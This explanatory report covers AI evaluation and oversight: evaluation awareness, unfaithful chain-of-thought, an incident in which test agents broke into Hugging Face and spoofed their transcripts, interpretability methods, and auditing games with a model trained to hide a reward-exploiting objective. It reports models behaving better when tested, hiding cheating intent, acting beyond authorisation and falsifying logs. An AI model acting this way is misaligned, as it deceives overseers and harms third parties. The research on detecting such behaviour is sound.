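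Automated tests cannot cover every input. If an auditor runs n tests and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 24,024 tests, that is roughly one in 8,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail 125 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and someone can deliberately break that assumption by hiding a fault behind a phrase that the tests are unlikely to include. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers. It describes experiments on online shopping and other tasks in which a hidden trigger, either in the user's request or in something the agent came across while working, changed the agent's behaviour.

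### When the model recognises the test

In the experiments on LIME and SHAP, Slack and colleagues built models that treated test records differently from real ones. A language model may learn a similar distinction in training without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters to a regulator because the model may then behave better than it would in use.

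In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5 and the human baseline was 0.92. These scores show how well models recognise a test when asked, not how often they mention it unprompted. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit.

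By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested was preventing some evaluators from reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in early testing by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, the model wrote so often that it thought it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user, when their reasoning described the situation as a test than when it did not.

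These measurements aren't comparable, and counts of written remarks miss any recognition that a model doesn't put into words. Researchers have begun to look for it in activations instead. The hiring audit could have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues drew their names from lists in famous published experiments, which were very probably in the models' training data. Some of the reversal might therefore be a response to a familiar test, a possibility the paper doesn't examine. An auditor could reduce the risk by swapping names in real past applications and running them through the employer's live system.

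The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models expects the companies that sign it to use test methods that minimise deception by the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about such methods for models released in 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported relevant measures. The other five mentioned none, though they may have taken some. Most of the measures, such as extra attempts and better tools, help a model show its full ability but do little about a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

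### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text can suggest a reason for the result, which an outside test does not provide. For example, a model that screens loans might write "the applicant lives in district B, so the risk is higher". But the text is itself an output of the model, and it may leave out factors that influenced the answer.

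Anthropic's researchers tested this with a variant of the matched pair. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions twice, with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers B, and then switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The hint has evidently influenced the answer. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They used six types of hint:

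- an opinion from the user or an expert;
- an earlier answer attributed to the model;
- a visual pattern that marks the right options;
- an answer in the question's metadata;
- code that reveals how the grader works;
- an answer that the prompt presents as obtained without authorisation.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

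Two models are a small sample. A later paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested twelve models with published weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. Among the answers that a hint influenced, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training and the model's family predicted this rate better than the model's size did.

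What an overseer can learn also depends on which text they can read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) checked the reasoning and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in the other study, mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5% of cases. An auditor who can read this model's full reasoning would usually find the hint, but a customer who sees only the answer rarely would.

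The exact percentages may be unreliable. The second study counts keywords such as "pattern", "source" or "evaluation", which can appear even when the model has not acknowledged any influence. When Young applied three scoring methods to one set of cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A legal threshold such as "80% faithful" would therefore mean little unless the rule also specified the questions, the hints and the scoring method.

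The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions with nothing planted in the prompt. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. It might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again with the rivers reversed, and justify each answer differently. Reasoning models did better than others in this study but were still not entirely faithful.

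### Reasoning can be useful without being complete

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean that a monitor has enough information to notice bad behaviour, even without a full account of the model's computation. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer sheet, writes "the file lists C", and then justifies C with an invented calculation. The justification is unfaithful, but anyone who reads the whole text can see the cheating.

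*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning is a real but fragile opportunity. On hard tasks, current models have to use the text as working memory, so they would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan without writing parts of it down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found evidence for this in 2025 when it repeated the hint test with clues so complicated that the model had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always revealed that the model had used them. The low figures for simple hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often written reasoning would reveal elaborate misconduct. They remain relevant to discrimination, because a name or a postcode is a very simple clue.

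Developers can accidentally destroy the opportunity to monitor a model through its written reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and future models might reason in activations instead of text. Training directly on the reasoning text can do more damage. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

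Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor. A supervisor who accepted reasoning text as a safeguard for an older model would have to reconsider that decision for GPT-6 Astra.

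### Reconstructing a motive after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows how much an investigator can learn from logs and written reasoning.

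In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

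Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. Their written reasoning explains why they carried on with the attack. They had read the research paper behind the test and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so much of the attack was based on a false belief. An investigator with only a log of the agents' commands would not have discovered that belief, and might well have concluded that they were stealing answers.

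METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The evidence for the sequence of events is strong. The researchers picked 100 messages at random, looked for the actions that produced them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts also support the finding that agents noticed the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

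The evidence on motive is weaker. The researchers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label every reason that appeared in their reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
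| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records. METR notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the labels carefully. The labelling model was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR's researchers. The searches found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but they could have missed some for the same reason.

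The labels also don't prove that the stated reasons caused the attack. An investigator could test this with an experiment similar to the hint experiments, by rerunning the agents, telling half of them that no scorer reads transcripts, and comparing how many in each group join the attack. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and METR could not query it.

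OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. OpenAI had less control over the seven questions, which the two agreed on together. Six closely match questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. A broader set that OpenAI provided later led METR to revise and expand its account considerably.

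### Action records or reasoning text?

Syed and colleagues expect that companies running AI agents will show compliance mainly by reconstructing inputs, tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software), approvals and outcomes, and less by presenting the chain of thought. This is an untested judgement from a literature review, but there is a good case for it. An agent may take hundreds of steps to make a payment. A supervisor who wants to know whether it exceeded its limit needs the amount, the limit and the approver's name. The agent's written thoughts add little, and the hint studies show that they may omit the reason for the payment.

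The Hugging Face case complicates this view, because the agents interfered with the record of their actions. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, an agent entered a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the reply "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them looked like small trials, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. The agents showed no similar effort to alter their written reasoning, and METR doesn't know why. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might behave differently.

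A log is therefore good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. The company can record commands outside the system the agent works in and compare them with the records of whoever received them, such as a bank or, in this case, Hugging Face. A compliance record also has to show that a person with the authority to approve an action did so. Agents on the message board asked each other for permission and issued vetoes, and some treated the answers as binding. When METR had an AI model review a malicious change that one agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code, the model suggested that the change was less worrying because other agents had approved it.

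Descriptions inside a log can also mislead. The agent that submitted the malicious change had labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Companies should have to keep the reasoning text because it can help an investigator recognise a false label, as it did with the scorer, and gives her claims to check against the other records. Penalising companies for what the text contains would be risky, since OpenAI's experiment on cheating suggests that training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning may change the reasoning but not the model's behaviour.

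## What can mechanistic interpretability establish about a model?

If the lender's network infers an applicant's postcode from shopping and phone data, a matched-pair audit cannot vary it, so an investigator who suspects the inference has to look for it in the network's activations. Mechanistic interpretability offers several methods, which support claims of different strength. A probe can show that the activations contain information about where an applicant lives. To show that this information affects the score, the investigator has to intervene inside the network, and tracing its path from input to score takes even more work.

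Most of the research is on language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that represent concepts. For example, moving the point in one direction might mean "more about France".

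### Probes: is the information there?

To train a probe, researchers collect examples that they have already labelled, run them through the model and record the activations h at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes as close as possible to the labels. Here p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. The model itself does not change.

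For the lender's network, the team would need applicants whose postcodes it knows from another source. It would train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does no better than guessing in the test, the claim fails, at least for this layer and this type of probe.

A harder test uses held-out data of a different kind from the training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to one of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used 4,046 prompts for training and, for the harder test, 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) and harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters. The probes were nearly perfect even on the prompts from other datasets.

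The same project shows how a probe can mislead. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, and the team noticed that they differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team made the formatting uniform. A postcode probe could likewise detect income instead of postcode, because richer people live in certain districts. The investigator should check how well income alone predicts the district, and whether the probe still works among applicants with similar incomes.

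Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is available. The network may compute where applicants live without using it in the score. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing and recommends following up with an intervention.

### Sparse autoencoders: can people label the parts?

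A probe can detect only the concepts an investigator chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list everything a layer represents, so that an investigator can read through the list. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

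The autoencoder converts x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets weak features to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number that the researchers choose. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.5 and three active features of strength 1, 2 and 1 has a total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A perfect reconstruction whose feature strengths add up to 12 has a total of 1.2, so training moves towards the simpler, less accurate one. Afterwards, people or another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. One label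 might be "legal terminology".

This formula does not guarantee that the features match concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four designs of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the common directions, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare fault.

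Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so there the same team used random baselines. They trained autoencoders in which they had fixed an important part at random values, or kept it close to them, and compared these with normal ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
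| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random autoencoder scores almost as high as a normal one, a high score is poor evidence that the features are real. But "random" is a little strong for one of the baselines, because each of its directions can turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

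The loss function also encourages an error called feature absorption. Suppose one feature stands for "lives in district B" and another for a large housing estate in that district. Both features should be active for residents of the estate, but the penalty is lower if the estate feature represents both facts and the district feature stays at zero. An investigator who used the district feature to count applicants from district B would then miss everyone on the estate. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall, the share of true cases in which the feature is active. Low recall means that the feature misses many of the cases its label describes.

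Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task. On the harmful-intent data, a single feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the new kinds of prompt. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when trained on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The DeepMind team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, although it kept them as a tool.

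*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The paper also notes that earlier successes, such as finding and removing a bias in a classifier, each concern a single example. Both studies tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few clear concepts, and one objection is that this could be false even if the features are real. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept. Either way, an investigator can't assume that an important property will have a feature of its own.

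The autoencoders helped the DeepMind team notice the formatting problem in its data, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can do this too. Autoencoders seem most useful for suggesting what to test. Several later designs are meant to fix known faults. One of these, Matryoshka, reduces absorption, and Smith and colleagues found it encouraging, but it is also one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the known directions.

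### Patching and steering: does it affect the output?

With activation patching, the investigator runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run into the other and measures what happens. Lan and colleagues write the score for a component k as

Δ(k) = F(second run with k copied from the first) − F(second run)

where F is the output of interest. For the lender's network, F could be the credit score. Take two invented applications with the same income and debts. The shopping data in one suggest that the applicant lives in district A, and those in the other suggest district B. The network gives the first 62 and the second 48, and the cut-off is 50. The team now reruns the district B application several times, each time with one component copied from the district A run:

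| Component copied from the A run | New score | Δ | Share of the 14-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 59 | 11 | 79% |
| Q | 57 | 9 | 64% |
| R | 48 | 0 | 0% |

Copying either P or Q turns this refusal into an acceptance, so both affect the decision. The shares add up to 143% because the effects overlap. P may feed into Q, or the two may carry the same information separately. To find out, the team can copy P again while holding Q at its district B value. If the score stays at 48, P affects the score only through Q.

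This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because the team changed the component and saw the result, but the experiment still needs controls. Copying P from another district B applicant should leave the score roughly unchanged. If the score jumps anyway, P carries something other than the district. The effect should also appear in many pairs of applications with different shopping data. Finally, the patched network contains a mixture of activations that might never occur in normal use, so its response may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

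The choice of F can change the ranking of components. Language models compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token and then convert it into a probability. Suppose one component raises a logit from −4 to −2 on one prompt, and another raises it from 0 to 1 on a second prompt. The first component has the larger effect on the logit, but it raises the probability by only 10 percentage points, compared with 23 for the other. An investigator who may choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore choose which component to blame, much as a lender can choose the reference group for a SHAP chart.

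Researchers who find several important components often claim that together they form a circuit. Let D(C) be the difference between the behaviour of the circuit C alone and that of the whole model. A good circuit has a small D. It should also be minimal, so that removing any component makes the match worse:

D(C without k) > D(C) for every k in C

A circuit that fails this test contains parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. If D(C) is large to begin with, the circuit is incomplete.

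Steering changes the activations without copying them from another run. The investigator adds a direction v with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses the concept. If suppressing the direction that a postcode probe found turns some refusals into acceptances, the network was using something along that direction. The natural control is a random direction of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network.

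Steering is often a poor way to control a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. This matters more to a developer who wants to fix a fault than to an investigator, who needs to know only whether the direction affects the model's behaviour.

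### Attribution graphs: how does the model get from input to output?

Patching one component at a time gives a list of parts, while an attribution graph is a proposed diagram of how the parts work together on a single prompt. The method in *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) starts with a replacement model. To build it, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate some of the model's internal blocks using features that people can label. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest contributions as arrows.

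In one of Anthropic's examples, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" to a group of features for Texas. Those features, together with features for "capital", lead to "Austin". This suggests that the model identified the state as a step towards the answer, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original. If the graph is right, swapping the Texas features in the original model for the California ones should change its answer to "Sacramento", and in Anthropic's test it did. If the answer had stayed the same, the proposed path would have been wrong or at least not the only one.

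The replacement model never imitates the original perfectly, and the difference appears in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can label. Two scores therefore measure how complete a graph is. The first is the share of influence on the answer that travels through labelled features rather than error nodes. The second is the share of the input to the important features that the graph accounts for. An independent analysis of two graphs about state capitals found that, after simplification, these scores averaged 0.53 and 0.83 respectively. Almost half of the influence on the answer therefore ran through parts that the simplified graphs did not explain, even for such easy questions.

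Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. An investigator examining one disputed decision would probably not have obtained a usable graph. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so explaining another applicant's refusal would require a new one. Orgad and colleagues add that many mechanistic studies of language models examine the choice of a single next token, whereas real answers run to hundreds of tokens.

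### Two accounts of one mechanism

Careful research teams can study the same behaviour and disagree about what produces it. Lan and colleagues describe a case involving small networks that had learned to combine symmetry operations, such as ways of shuffling five objects. Chughtai and co-authors (2023) concluded that the networks used one algorithm, while Stander and co-authors (2024) proposed a different one for the same task. Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and co-authors reconciled them, showing that each was partly right and that their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

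The third team also had a better test, which was to turn its explanation into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof guarantees very little. For 45% of the networks the team had trained, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. This is about the strictest check available, but these networks have a single hidden layer, and nobody can yet do the same for a large language model.

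Some disagreements about how a model works may never be resolved, because several explanations can fit equally well. Take a light with two switches that is on when exactly one of them is up. A network could compute this as "at least one is up, but not both" or as "the first is up and the second is down, or the reverse". Both give the same result for all four positions of the switches, so no test of the output can tell them apart. Looking inside the network may not settle the question either. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and co-authors (2025), who argue that several distinct circuits can match a behaviour equally well, and Sutter and co-authors (2025), who found that a common way of matching an algorithm to a network can become too permissive to be informative. If researchers may use any translation between the two, however complicated, they can make almost any algorithm fit.

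An investigator can often avoid this problem by making a smaller claim. Two teams may disagree about which algorithm the lender's network runs and still agree that component P changes the score when the district changes. A supervisor concerned about discrimination needs to know about component P's effect much more than which algorithm the network runs. The ambiguity becomes serious when a developer claims to have explained the whole behaviour and uses the explanation to predict how the model will act in new situations.

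### The Jacobian lens

The most substantial advance of 2026 comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way of reading activations as words, which they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number at the end of a calculation would change if each number at an earlier stage changed slightly. The researchers calculated it from a middle layer to the last one, and averaged the result over positions in the text and a thousand prompts:

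J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(middle layer)

They then multiply an activation vector h by J and apply the model's final step, which converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers measured how strongly the activation points in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

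On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the "ant" direction might contain some "6", the team also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

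In another experiment, researchers built probe directions for the unspoken step in 90 questions and split each into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented it from acting through the first part. Most of what the probe had picked up therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

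The paper also gives a clear example of information that is present but unused in a particular task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Because the same information at the same layers affected some tasks and not others, an investigator has to test its effect on the particular decision in dispute.

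The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison for general readers. The lens's value as evidence does not depend on whether the comparison holds. The lens has practical advantages over older methods. Unlike a probe, it can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Its labels come from the model's own vocabulary, whereas people have to invent labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers compute the lens once for a model and can then apply it to any prompt, but they have to compute a new attribution graph for each prompt.

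### How well the lens holds up

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored its negative results on sparse autoencoders. He and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights.

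Nanda's team succeeded in experiments on translation and spelling mistakes but failed in those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to his team's errors or to a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the team could not rule out the sceptic's explanation for Qwen. He suspects that the questions were too easy. Nanda nevertheless accepts the paper's central claims. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also notes that it finds the variables a model is working with, such as "spider", but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them.

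His team used only 25 short prompts to produce the lens, instead of a thousand, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten work almost as well. A supervisor with access to the weights could therefore produce her own lens instead of relying on the developer's.

A theoretical paper from October 2026 examines what the averaging does. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and they demonstrate this on four language models with published weights. They then show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

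strength(v) = a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, with ρ₁ high if the effect stays the same from one token to the next and ρ₂ high if it stays the same across contexts.

Suppose a direction always has an effect of size 10 that is steady across tokens, so that ρ₁ is 1. If it pushes the output the same way in every context, its strength is 10. If it pushes one way in three contexts out of four and the opposite way in the fourth, its strength is the average, (30 − 10) / 4 = 5. If the contexts are evenly split, its strength is zero, even though it has a large effect every time. The lens could therefore miss a mechanism whose effect depends heavily on context, which might include a hidden rule that applies only to certain customers. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed their predictions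 on small artificial models and also proposed variants of the lens that respond to faster changes between tokens. These variants may ease the limit that ρ₁ imposes, but they do not address the problem of context.

### Finding a mechanism and showing that none exists

One well-controlled intervention can establish that a mechanism exists, even if the team cannot explain the rest of the network. If suppressing the postcode direction in the network's activations turns refusals into acceptances, suppressing random directions does not, and the result holds for new applicants, then something along the postcode direction affects the decisions of this version of the network.

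To show that the network has no such mechanism, the team would have to rule out every place it could be and every input that could trigger it. If a search finds nothing, that might equally mean that the method missed it. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Three autoencoder designs missed more than 90% of the known directions in a setting easier than a real model. Patching can miss a component that has a backup. If the network uses whichever of P and Q is stronger, and both carry the district, removing only one changes nothing.

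Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. The lens could miss a concept that has no single-token name. A harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might also become automatic, like continuing a text in Spanish, and no longer depend on the part of the model that the lens can read.

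How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the method finds a mechanism that is really there. Call that rate s, and let p be the probability that a supervisor gives to the mechanism before the search. If the method raises no false alarms, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If there is a 20% chance that a model contains a particular mechanism, an empty search lowers that chance to about 2% when the method finds nine out of ten such mechanisms, but only to 15% when it finds three out of ten. Nobody knows what share a method finds in a large language model in real use. Auditing games, in which one team plants a fault for others to find, can give an estimate for planted faults.

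A lender can still support a narrower denial by suppressing the postcode direction, rerunning 10,000 past applications and showing that no decision changed. This would be good evidence, but only about that direction and those applicants. The supervisor should then ask for a new probe, trained on the activations that remain after the suppression. If the new probe can still predict the district, the network held the information in more than one place, and the first experiment tested only part of it.

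## Have internal methods found faults that outside tests missed?

Nobody knows what share of a real model's faults an audit finds. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and then checks the auditors' report against it, which makes it possible to measure the share of planted faults that auditors find. In several games since 2025, internal methods have found faults that ordinary questioning missed. In the largest comparison so far, however, the most successful tools were better ways of prompting the model, which need no access to its weights or activations.

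### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a separate program, called a reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit the reward model's mistakes even when this made its answers worse for the user.

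They wrote fictional documents describing 52 such mistakes, for example giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit most of the mistakes but held a few back. The finished model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective when asked.

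Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive models, sorts auditing methods into training-data analysis, black-box techniques and white-box techniques. The winning teams used all three between them. They searched the training documents, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and examined features from a sparse autoencoder. The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result is weaker evidence for internal methods than it first appears. Being able to search the documents used to plant the objective is a large advantage, and a fault that arises by accident may leave no such documents.

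Later work separates the two advantages a little. Researchers at Anthropic rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released it with its training data. Simple black-box methods again failed to uncover the objective. An autoencoder trained on the original Llama model gave a useful clue by showing that a feature related to reinforcement learning (training by reward) was active. An auditor would still have to work out what the model was trying to get rewarded for.

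*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a note on the forum LessWrong, examined a model from this line of work and found features that reliably separated responses that hid the objective from responses that admitted it. But the difference partly reflected pre-existing patterns of wording that the training had amplified. An auditor who found such a feature could mistake a writing style for an intention to conceal.

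Anthropic's interpretability researchers have produced the clearest sign that internal methods can work without the training data. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, they describe a tool called an NLA that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

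### Agents that can play the game again

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because its members then know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, so results from four teams can't show how much each tool contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses this by using an AI agent as the investigator, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like.

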